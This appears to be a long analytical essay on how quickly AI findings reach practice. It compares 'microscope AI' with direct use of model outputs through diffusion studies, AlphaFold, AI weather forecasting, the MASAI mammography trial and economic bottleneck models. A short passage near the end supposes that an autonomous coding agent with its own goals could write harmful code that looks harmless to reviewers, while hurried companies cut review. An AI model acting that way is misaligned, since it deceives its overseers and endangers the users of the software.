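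The farmers usually heard about the seed first from salesmen, but it was mainly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it. They wanted to know whether it would do well on land like theirs, and corn gives only one harvest a year. A farmer who watched his neighbour's field for two summers, planted a small plot in the third and switched completely in the fourth would have spent three years testing the seed, even if learning what it was had taken him perhaps ten minutes.

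Profit mattered too. The economic historian Richard Sutch argues that the severe drought of 1936 led farmers to switch to hybrid seed sooner than they otherwise would have, because hybrids tolerated drought better. Varieties released after 1936 had other advantages, which gave late adopters a financial reason to switch.

The economist Zvi Griliches (1957) fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a WIPO working paper, give the formula, which in simpler notation is:

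share at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

*K* is the share at which growth stops, *b* is the speed and *a* sets the curve's position in time. Going from 10% to 90% of the final share takes about 4.4/*b* years, or five years if *b* is 0.88 and ten if *b* is 0.44. If every farmer hears about a seed two years earlier and nothing else changes, the curve shifts two years earlier but gets no steeper.

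The shape of the curve doesn't show why people waited. An S can appear when the main cause of delay is learning, because news and confidence spread from neighbour to neighbour, or when it is profit, because the seed becomes worth buying on some farms before others. To tell which, researchers need to ask people what they knew and when, as Gross did.

### Twenty-six years for an ultrasound scan

Doctors face several kinds of delay at once. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, divided the histories of seven British health measures into stages. One measure was ultrasound screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, which are bulges in the body's main artery that can burst and kill. A scan can find one in time for surgeons to repair it.

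Hanney and colleagues give exact dates for some events and the number of years between the others, which puts the stages at about:

- 1983: researchers settle on screening as the measure to test, and research on people begins
- 1984: a study of screening in one community begins
- 1989: the first large randomised trial begins
- 2003: the first research review brings the evidence together
- 2008: a national policy statement recommends screening
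- 2009: national roll-out begins.

Some of these dates are estimates. The randomised trial began two years before the community study reported its results in 1991, so researchers saved time by overlapping the stages.

Testing took about 20 of the 26 years. An aneurysm may take years to burst, and researchers have to wait for enough deaths to show whether screening prevents them. Officials and doctors may have done some learning in the five years between the review and the policy, but they also had to decide whether screening was worth the money. Starting the programme took the final year.

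Here are five of the seven cases, with the years that each stage took:

| Measure | Before research on people | Research on people, up to the first review | Review to policy | Policy to roll-out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, a heart and blood pressure drug | 3 | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Aneurysm screening | 0 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
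| Cognitive behavioural therapy for depression | 15 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy for schizophrenia | 17 | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |

The time between policy and roll-out is the most informative about human learning. Doctors already knew how to prescribe pills, so the two drugs took no time at this stage, while the talking therapies took eight and ten years. Money may explain some of the delay, but therapists also have to learn a difficult skill, much of it through supervised practice, and a national service needs thousands of them.

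Regulators' review of applications causes less of the delay than people might expect. A study of American drugs from the 1980s and 1990s, included in a review by Morris and colleagues, found that companies spent about six years testing a drug on people and then waited another year and a half for approval. But regulators also decide how much testing a company has to do, so they strongly influence the first six years. Genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years from discovery to approval, according to WIPO. Rules also affect how quickly a product spreads after approval. Genetically modified cotton took roughly ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had a simpler approval process.

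Equipment can take even longer to reach practice. Bell Labs made a silicon solar cell in 1954, and Fink and colleagues estimate that solar power took an average of 56 years to arrive in the 35 countries with reliable estimates. An engineer could learn in an afternoon how a solar panel works, but for decades the panels were too expensive for most uses.

Incentives affect how soon anyone starts work on a finding. In the study that followed promising laboratory findings forward in time, those with an author from industry reached human testing about eight times as fast as the others, with a plausible range of 3 to 19 times. But companies may have chosen findings that were already close to being useful, so hiring an industry scientist wouldn't necessarily speed up a project that much.

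### How much of the delay is learning?

None of these studies measured learning separately, so its share can only be estimated indirectly. For the two drugs and aneurysm screening, the time from the first review to the start of roll-out was between 20% and 30% of the total. Doctors and officials probably spent a smaller share learning, because they were also arguing about money and priorities. But Hanney and colleagues stop counting when roll-out begins, and doctors may take years after that to change what they do.

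Eye examinations for people with diabetes show how slow the last step can be. A landmark trial published in 1981 linked early treatment to better outcomes. The American Diabetes Association published guidelines in 1988, but Balas and Boren found that only 38.4% of patients were getting the recommended yearly examination in the late 1990s. The recommendation is short, and a doctor needs no new skill to refer a patient to an eye clinic.

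Some doctors may never have read the sentence, since few can keep up with the literature. But there is evidence that many doctors knew what to do and didn't do it. Balas and Boren cite an analysis of 33 studies, with 1,547 clinicians and 54,693 patients, which found that simply prompting clinicians increased preventive care by 13.1%. The gain ranged from 5.8% for cervical smears to 18.3% for flu vaccination, and was no larger in longer studies. The prompts probably worked mostly as reminders, since we would expect the effect to build up over time if they were teaching clinicians something new.

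Experts can also be slow to absorb evidence. They took 13 years to recommend thrombolytic drugs for heart attacks after trials had shown that the drugs helped. Doctors gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years without evidence that it worked. Experts could have corrected both mistakes sooner, without another trial, by combining the existing results and taking them seriously. This harm came from slow human learning, and software that keeps reviews up to date could reduce it.

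Manufacturing offers a rough comparison. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that science most commonly takes about three years to spread between universities, or between universities and companies. Adams found that science takes about 20 years to affect productivity. These figures measure different things, because a few scientists can take up an idea long before it changes an industry's output, but most of the 20 years still seems to come after someone in the industry has learned about the research.

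All these stages affect direct use of a model too. If a model recommends a drug and nobody understands why it works, doctors still need a trial to find out whether it does. Suppose people need *A* years to absorb a concept from a model and the remaining stages take *S* years. Microscope AI then takes *A* + *S* years and direct use takes *S*, so microscope AI takes (*A* + *S*)/*S* times as long. For example, if experts need six months to understand a new drug target and the other stages take 12.5 years:

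(0.5 + 12.5) / 12.5 = 1.04

In medicine, microscope AI would be only 4% slower. But suppose the concept is a way to speed up a computer program, and developers can test and install the change in one week. With six months of learning added, microscope AI would take 27 weeks instead of one.

The tumour adipose feature, the warning sign in colon cancer, is close to the medical extreme. Even if pathologists needed six weeks to learn it, that would be less than 3% of the four or more years a study of new patients would take.

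Learning sometimes adds less time than that, because experts can study why a drug works while its trial is running, just as the aneurysm researchers started their randomised trial before the earlier study had finished. But when a trial depends on what people have learned, the learning has to come first. For example, pathologists have to recognise the tumour adipose feature before anybody can test whether their judgements help patients.

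Direct use also doesn't save practitioners the time it takes to learn a new skill. If a model invented a better talking therapy, human therapists would still have to learn it, whether or not researchers had worked out why it was better. The only way to avoid the eight or ten years of the British cases would be to let a machine deliver the therapy.

### Are the delays getting shorter?

Fink and colleagues have the newest estimates for technology, extending earlier work by Comin and Martí Mestieri to 31 technologies in 139 countries and adding electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile networks. The average delay was 41 years, close to Comin and Hobijn's 45. It ranged from 117 years for mechanised spindles, invented in 1779, to two years for 4G mobile networks, which appeared in 2009. The delay was 14 years for kidney transplants and 13 for heart surgery, although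 these estimates cover only 24 and 16 countries.

Newer technologies arrive sooner after they are invented. In advanced economies, the delay is 0.68% shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so one invented a century later arrives in about half the time (e^(−0.68) ≈ 0.51). In developing economies, the delay shrinks by 1.22% a year. Fink and colleagues summarise the change as a fall from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure is puzzling because the only post-2000 technologies in their main table are 3G and 4G networks, which average seven and two years.

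There are two reasons for caution about the trend. Data that stop in 2023 can't show a delay of more than 14 years for a technology invented in 2009, and the average may leave out countries that haven't adopted it yet. The new technologies are also mostly digital, so they spread easily because people already have electricity, phones and the internet. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. Electric cars, which need chargers and factories, took an average of 37 years to be adopted, counting from a 1973 prototype.

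Knowledge is spreading faster. WIPO found that the time before an invention is first cited in a patent from another country has halved over the past 50 years. In 1988 these foreign citations took 12% longer to appear than domestic ones, but by 2020 the difference had nearly vanished. An inventor who cites a patent has presumably learned something from it, so this is the best sign in these data that the learning part of the delay is shrinking. The citations come from specialists, however, who have good reasons to follow each other's work.

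Medicine seems to be doing less well. Knowledge in drug and biotechnology patents used to spread up to 10% faster than the average for all fields. WIPO found that this reversed in the early 2010s, and that the knowledge later spread as much as 25% slower than average. An older comparison of American drugs found that the time from the start of human testing to approval fell only slightly, from 8.2 years in a 1991 study to 7.5 years in one from 2003.

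The COVID-19 vaccines show that people can greatly shorten some of these stages when they have to. Early in the pandemic, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined how the usual 17 years might be cut to 17 months. Regulators in several countries authorised vaccines before the end of 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped their trials, and regulators examined data as they came in. The disease was also so common that trials collected enough cases within months. Scientists had been working on the underlying methods for decades, so getting from research to vaccine took much longer than a year.

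Few of those shortcuts would help with a disease that kills slowly. But wherever people shorten testing, approval and manufacturing, human learning becomes a larger share of the remaining delay. Six months of learning is about 4% of a 13-year delay. If the other stages shrank from 12.5 years to 18 months, the same six months would be a quarter of the total.

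## What does using a model's outputs directly achieve in the same time?

Biologists, weather forecasters and radiologists already act on the outputs of models that nobody can fully explain. Biologists and forecasters were using such models regularly less than two years after the methods were published. None of the three groups had to study the models' internals first, but they still check the outputs, which takes from a day to several years.

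### Two hundred million protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment may take months. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence. In a blind test in 2020, it predicted shapes that experimenters hadn't yet made public. Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024), in *AlphaFold two years on*, say that AlphaFold came close to experimental accuracy for most of the proteins, which programs had rarely done before. All three work at Google DeepMind, but much of the evidence they review comes from other groups.

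DeepMind released AlphaFold in 2021, and its database soon held 360,000 predicted protein structures. By 2022 it held 214 million. If a laboratory needed three months per structure, finding that many by experiment would take over 50 million laboratory-years. By January 2023, papers that used AlphaFold also accounted for about 850 entries in the main public archive of experimental structures.

*The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* reports that the share of amino acids in human proteins with a known or predicted structure rose from 48% to 76%, and that the number of human proteins with no structural information fell from 5,027 to 29.

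AlphaFold's predictions are slightly less accurate than experiments. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a comparison with 215 experimental structures, in which the median error was 1.0 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre). Two experimental structures of the same protein, from different kinds of crystal, typically differ by 0.6 ångströms. These 215 proteins were also hard cases. Crystallographers can often avoid extra experiments by starting from a good guess at a protein's shape. This had probably failed for all 215, but it worked for 208 of them when AlphaFold's predictions were used as the guess.

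Users first check a prediction's confidence score, which runs from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. A low score often means that part of the protein has no fixed shape. When a conclusion matters, they also do an experiment. For example, one group studied how the protein DONSON helps cells copy their DNA. They used AlphaFold to test DONSON against 70 other proteins and built a model from the most confident predictions. The predictions helped them choose which laboratory experiments to do, and the experiments confirmed the model.

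Roney and Ovchinnikov studied AlphaFold's behaviour to find out what it had learned. They gave it candidate shapes of varying quality, without the evolutionary data it normally uses, and found that its confidence closely tracked how good each shape was. They proposed that AlphaFold had learned an energy function, a rule for judging how well a sequence fits a shape. This may be an important insight about proteins, but biologists could use AlphaFold's predictions without waiting for it.

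### A forecast without the equations

Traditional weather forecasts come from computers that solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has also built a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), trained on records of past weather. ECMWF researchers described AIFS in 2024, and the centre put it into operation on 25 February 2025, at most 14 months later.

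ECMWF (2025) reports that AIFS beats physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks. A forecast also takes about 1,000 times less energy. ECMWF was evaluating its own system. On 1 July 2025 it added a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF says this version also beat physics-based models on many measures, though it ran at a lower resolution.

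AIFS still depends on physics. ECMWF runs its traditional physics-based model alongside AIFS, which starts its forecasts from that model's estimate of the current weather. Researchers have also built some physical limits into the network, such as preventing rainfall from being less than zero. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that these limits substantially improved AIFS's forecasts of rain and snow. The researchers already knew about these limits, so they could add them without learning anything new from the model.

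Forecasts are unusually easy to check, because anyone can compare Thursday's forecast with Thursday's weather. A centre that issued four forecasts a day would have 1,460 to score after a year. Forecasters can therefore use AIFS's record to judge how far to trust it, even if they don't know why it predicts rain.

### One radiologist instead of two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists examine each woman's mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening supported by a commercial AI system. The system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas. In the AI group, one radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second read those that scored 10.

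The main result was the number of interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that means roughly 82 cancers against 93, and chance alone often produces a gap of 11. The finding, as HealthDay (2026) correctly reports, is that AI-supported screening was not worse than the standard method by more than a preset margin. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates this by presenting the gap as a clear improvement.

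There is better evidence that the AI helped radiologists find cancers. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, says that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result. If we combine these percentages with the interval cancer rates, screening found about:

with AI: 1.55 × 0.805 / 0.195 = 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women

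without AI: 1.76 × 0.738 / 0.262 = 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women

That agrees with the 29% increase in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later as interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm, so a 29% rise in detection doesn't mean women's health improved by 29%.

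The reduction in work is easier to quantify. Lund University reports that screen reading fell by 44%, so a clinic that screened 10,000 women would need about 11,200 readings instead of 20,000.

Gommers and colleagues published these results in January 2026 and concluded that health services may consider using the system. The software was already on sale when the trial began, and radiologists already knew how to read mammograms. Most of the delay came from waiting to see which women developed cancer.

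### Do people improve the model's answers?

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who didn't. No group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's judgement or made it worse.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It puts their 370 results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

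On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment tested the same kind of AI support on different tasks. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake:

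| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. The arithmetic shows why this matters. If a person overrules the AI in a share *o* of yes-or-no cases, and is right to do so in a share *r* of those, the accuracy of the pair is:

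AI's accuracy + *o* × (2*r* − 1)

Overruling the AI therefore helps only if the person is right in more than half of the cases they overrule. For example, someone who overruled the AI on 20 of 100 hotel reviews and was right about 8 of them would correct 8 mistakes and introduce 12, lowering accuracy from 73% to 69%, as in the experiment.

Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference on average. This weakens the hope that a little understanding will make direct use much better. But people saw these explanations alongside individual outputs while they were making decisions. Microscope AI would require them to learn a concept from the model's internals and practise it beforehand, so the result is only weak evidence about what that would achieve.

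The results also varied widely. For tasks where people wrote or made something, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.19), though this could be chance. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations, and only three experiments divided the work in advance so that each side did what it was better at. The newest experiments are from mid-2023. As models improve, AI alone will do better on more tasks, and if the pattern holds, people will more often make its answers worse.

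Keeping a person involved may still make sense. Suppose a human checker introduces 400 extra mistakes in 10,000 cases, each costing £100, but also prevents one disaster costing £1 million. The checker lowers accuracy by four percentage points but saves £960,000 overall. An experiment with a few hundred ordinary cases would pick up the extra mistakes but probably not the disaster.

### Three quarters of firms haven't started

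People who use a model's outputs directly don't have to learn why an output is right, but they still have to adopt the model and do something with what it produces. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses were using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, tabulates the Bureau's later results, in which the share reached 24.6% in early October.

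The Bureau then changed the question to ask about "Super Intelligence", to comply with an executive order. The share of firms answering yes fell to 24.2%, but IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. In the next survey, 25.0% said yes. About a quarter of firms use AI, and before the change that share had been growing by about eight percentage points a year. That is much faster than the 3.2 points a year that Balas and Boren calculated for medical procedures, but at this rate AI use would still take three more years to reach half of all firms.

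Large firms are more likely to use AI. A chart in Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, puts use at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% among those with one to four. This helps explain why survey estimates differ. If one firm with 1,000 workers uses AI and nine firms with ten workers each don't, only 10% of firms use it, but 92% of workers are at a firm that does. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the Bureau's figure of 18% for December 2025 with 78% from a survey that weights firms by employment. Weighting can't explain the whole gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports 32% when the Bureau's own data are weighted by employment, so the surveys must also differ in who was asked or how.

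*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

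### Seventeen times the code

Software developers are some of the heaviest users of AI, and they show what happens after people adopt it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on a task alone. Developers who had adopted all of them produced:

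| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues think human work explains most of this decline. An agent can write code in minutes, but people still review it and decide what to release. In their model, AI's work and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. To see what this means, take a single stage of production where AI's work, *A*, and human effort, *H*, both start at 1 and matter equally:

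output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−⅓)

The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If *A* rises to 10, output rises by only 26%, and further increases in *A* add little. If *H* also doubles, output rises to 2.5 times the original. The equal weights are only an illustration, but output has a ceiling whatever the weights are, as long as people still have to do part of the work.

The study also covers four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good, or people need time to discover them.

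These findings are limited because developers chose for themselves whether to adopt the tools, and the data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Release counts also don't measure any improvement in what each release contains. But if the results are roughly right, a team that skips the work of understanding its code can still spend most of its time waiting for people.

### What direct use costs

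People who don't know why an output is right may not notice when it is wrong. DeepMind built the AlphaFold database from protein sequences catalogued by April 2021, some of which biologists have since corrected. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) reports that 631 of the 20,504 full-length human structures, or 3.1%, were based on sequences that conflicted with the June 2025 catalogue. AlphaFold's confidence score didn't reflect these conflicts, because it applies to the shape predicted for the old sequence. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an update that realigned the database with the catalogue after several years.

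A perfect understanding of AlphaFold wouldn't have prevented this problem, since somebody still had to check the sequences. Understanding is more useful when a model has learned a shortcut. Suppose a hospital used one type of scanner for women with symptoms, and a screening system rated mammograms as risky partly because of a faint mark that scanner left. The system would look accurate at that hospital but do worse at a clinic with different scanners. Researchers who examined the system's internals might find the shortcut in advance, while a clinic that relied on outcomes might need two years to notice the missed cancers.

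A related problem is that AIFS learned from past weather, which by definition contains no heatwave as extreme as a new record. It might still predict one well if it has learned how heat builds up, but forecasters couldn't tell much about that from its average score. If one day in 1,000 is that extreme, a model could fail on all of those days and its accuracy would fall by only 0.1%. Forecasters can get some protection by also running the physics-based model and looking more closely when the two forecasts differ widely.

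Microscope AI was meant to avoid the danger of systems that take actions. AlphaFold, AIFS and the screening software only produce a structure, a forecast or a score, and people or other programs decide what to do with it. Using their outputs directly can therefore provide large benefits without the agents that worried Olah, at least where people need only a prediction.

The newest coding tools in Demirer and colleagues' study, however, are agents that can work on a task unsupervised until a person reviews the result. An agent with access to other computers could do damage before the review, and if it had goals of its own, it might write harmful code that looked harmless to the reviewer. Review also slows releases, so a company in a hurry has a strong reason to do less of it. Less review would let the company release more software, but it would also remove a chance for somebody to stop a dangerous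 change.

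## How much value is lost by waiting for people to understand?

No published study seems to estimate how much people would lose by waiting to understand a model's findings before using them. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) come closest in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They consider the objection that insisting on human-led research would let people die of a disease that AI could have cured years sooner. They accept that understanding has an opportunity cost but don't estimate it.

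A rough estimate is still possible. Waiting delays benefits, leaves some findings unused because nobody has time to learn them, and slows research that machines could otherwise do quickly.

### The cost of a delay

Suppose a finding would bring the same benefit every year forever. Economists usually count a future benefit as worth less than the same benefit today. If its value falls at a rate *r* for each year of waiting, then a delay of *L* years loses this share of the total:

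share lost = 1 − e^(−*rL*)

| Delay | Lost at 2% a year | Lost at 5% a year | Lost at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 2 years | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| 10 years | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 17 years | 29% | 57% | 82% |

The formula should include only the extra delay that learning causes. Medical research may take 17 years to reach patients, but direct use has to wait for most of that time too. If experts need six months to understand a new drug target before anyone can test it, microscope AI loses 2.5% of the value at an annual rate of 5%, however long the trials take.

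The loss is larger when the benefit doesn't last. Suppose developers could install the faster program in one week, or in 27 weeks if they had to understand it first, and another program will replace it after a year. Direct use gives them 51 weeks of benefit and microscope AI gives them 25, so waiting loses about half the benefit. If a finding becomes obsolete after *T* years, the share lost is (1 − e^(−*rL*)) / (1 − e^(−*rT*)). With *r* at 5%, a two-year wait for something that would have been useful for five years loses 43% of its value, compared with 10% if it never became obsolete.

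Delays also add up when each finding depends on the one before. Ten successive improvements to the program would take ten weeks with direct use and 270 weeks with microscope AI. The tenth would arrive five years later with microscope AI, which loses 22% of its value even if the benefit lasts forever.

A small percentage loss can still be serious. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year, a six-month wait means 500 people die who would have been saved, whatever the discount rate.

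### Findings that nobody has time to learn

Suppose again that software finds 10,000 concepts a year and experts have time to learn 400 of them. Under microscope AI, the other 9,600 produce nothing. How much that matters depends on how the value is spread, and on whether people can tell which concepts are valuable before they learn them:

| How the value is spread | Lost if people learn the best 400 | Average loss if they choose at random |
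|---|---|---|
| Every concept is worth the same | 96% | 96% |
| The second-best concept is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on | 33% | 96% |
| 100 concepts hold 90% of the value | 10% | 96% |

So concentrated value helps only if people can find the valuable concepts. In the last row, if a filter found only half of the 100 valuable concepts, the loss would be about 55%.

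One result suggests that value can be very concentrated. The tumour adipose feature alone achieved at least 81% of the improvement over guessing that Wulczyn and colleagues' model made. However, they identified the feature from the model's outputs, and the model did only one narrow task. Value may be much more spread out in Go, since much of the programs' remaining advantage over professionals seems to lie in complicated middle-game positions that rarely repeat.

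To combine the losses from limited throughput and delay, multiply the shares of value that remain after each. If people keep 67% of the value by learning the best 400 concepts, as in the middle row, and a two-year delay leaves 90% of that, they end up with 61% and lose 39%.

This comparison favors direct use because it assumes that people could use all 10,000 findings immediately. If they had to check each finding first and could check only 2,000 a year, microscope AI would lose 80% compared with direct use, instead of 96%, assuming all concepts are equally valuable.

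### Speeding up everything except people

Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on computing, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If people's work takes up a share *h* of the original time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

For example, suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people need 20 of them to learn and check what a model has found. If the other 80 days of work become ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, which is 3.6 times faster. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) suggests that AI could make some cognitive research tasks up to about 100 times faster. If the other work sped up that much, the project would take 20.8 days. Even if the other work became instant, the project would take 20 days, so the maximum speedup is a factor of five,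 or 1/*h*.

Once machines are fast, shortening the human step helps more than speeding up the machines further. With the other work ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, 20 of them for the human step. Halving the human step would cut the total to 18 days, while making all the machine work instant would cut it only to 20.

The relative speed advantage of direct use over microscope AI also grows as machines improve. Suppose microscope AI requires 20 days of human learning and checking, while direct use requires only five days of checking. If the other work still takes its original 80 days, microscope AI takes 100 days and direct use takes 85, which is little reason to give up on understanding. If the other work becomes instant, they take 20 and five days, so direct use is four times as fast.

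*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to hardware design with the shares reversed. If AI speeds up a fifth of the work by 20 times, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster. According to the paper, though, real work doesn't happen in a neat sequence. Producing designs faster won't help, for example, if finished ones are already waiting for a reviewer.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the human effort a task requires. In its model, a task consists of many decisions, and people have to specify the novel ones because an AI can't infer what they want. People also check outputs and correct errors. In one simulation where 30% of decisions were novel, people spent about 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. Better agents cut this to 0.36, but even perfect agents couldn't bring it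 below 0.3.

A task with twice as many decisions therefore takes twice the human effort, however good the agents are. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from his assumptions. It could be wrong if agents learned what people wanted during the task, or if one general instruction settled many decisions. Automatic checking would also reduce the effort, as it did for proofs in Lean, but people would still have to say what they wanted.

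### Moving people to the slow step

Amdahl's limit of five applies when a laboratory keeps the same number of people on the human tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) allows the laboratory to move its budget between tasks. If AI made 80% of research tasks almost free, the laboratory could put five times as many people on each remaining task. Research would then be up to 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, if the remaining tasks limited it in the way Amdahl's law describes.

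Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a similar model for AI research. The limit when machine work becomes unlimited is:

(1/*h*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

Here *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily some tasks can make up for others. Setting *σ* to 0.5 gives a limit of 25, the same as in Benjamin Jones's model. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which raises the limit to about 62.

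| Model | What it assumes about people | Limit when people do 20% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law | The same number work on each human task | 5 times as fast |
| Benjamin Jones | The budget moves to the human tasks | 25 times as fast |
| Tadepalli | Researchers move, and other tasks make up for the slow ones more easily | 62 times as fast |

The higher limits apply to throughput rather than latency, so a patient waiting for a particular treatment is still stuck with Amdahl's limit.

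The results are also sensitive to *σ*, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.61 more than doubles the limit. Benjamin Jones cites estimates from hundreds of fields of science and technology that put the typical value near 0.5. To show how strong bottlenecks can be, he notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists haven't come to understand the economy nearly that much faster.

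### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, compare an economy where AI can work alone with one where it can only advise people. Workers in their model face problems of varying difficulty and solve the ones they know enough to solve. A worker who gets stuck can ask somebody more knowledgeable, which takes some of the helper's time. Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work to do and that computing power is plentiful compared with human time.

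In one economic model, output is provably higher when AI can work alone than when it can only give advice. An AI that only gives advice needs people to advise, and there are too few of them to use all the computing power.

A simplified example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose there are 100 people who can each solve 40% of problems, and 1,000 AI agents that can each solve 60%. Advising on a problem takes half as long as working on it. People ask for help with the 60% of problems they can't solve, so 30 agents can advise them all. With this help, the people solve 60 problems out of 100. If the other 970 agents could work alone, they would solve another 582 in the same time. The gap would be smaller if there were fewer agents or too few problems to work on.

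Microscope AI is more restrictive than AI that only advises, because people can't ask the AI about each problem and have to learn what it knows instead. Ide and Talamàs can't show what this learning would achieve, because everyone's knowledge is fixed in their model. But if the 100 people in the example learned everything the agents knew, they would solve 60 problems by themselves, as many as they solve with advice. They could also keep solving problems if they lost access to the AI. However, the agents would do none of their own work.

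Not everybody benefits from the extra output. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable people earn more when AI can work alone, because it can do routine work for them. The least knowledgeable earn more when AI can only advise, because it helps them without competing for their jobs.

### When checking is the scarce resource

Ide and Talamàs's AI can work alone without anybody checking what it produces. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, start from the opposite assumption, that an agent's work contributes to the economy only if people can verify it. They compare the cost of getting an AI to do a task with the cost of checking the result. The cost of doing the task falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of checking depends on people:

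cost of checking = wage × time until the outcome is known / experience

An error in a program may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to fail. An experienced person can often judge the outcome sooner, but usually charges more. For example, an expert with twice a colleague's experience and three times the wage costs 1.5 times as much per year of experience.

Suppose agents can do 80 of 100 tasks more cheaply than people, and people can afford to check 50 of those 80. In this model, only those 50 count as useful output. Companies may still let agents do the other 30 because it is cheap, but Catalini and colleagues treat that work as a hidden cost that consumes resources and creates risk.

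They conclude that the limit is "not comprehension but verification bandwidth". A person may be able to judge one agent's work but not have time to judge the work of 100. If so, giving up on understanding wouldn't remove the human limit, and microscope AI would lose less value compared with direct use than Ide and Talamàs's model suggests.

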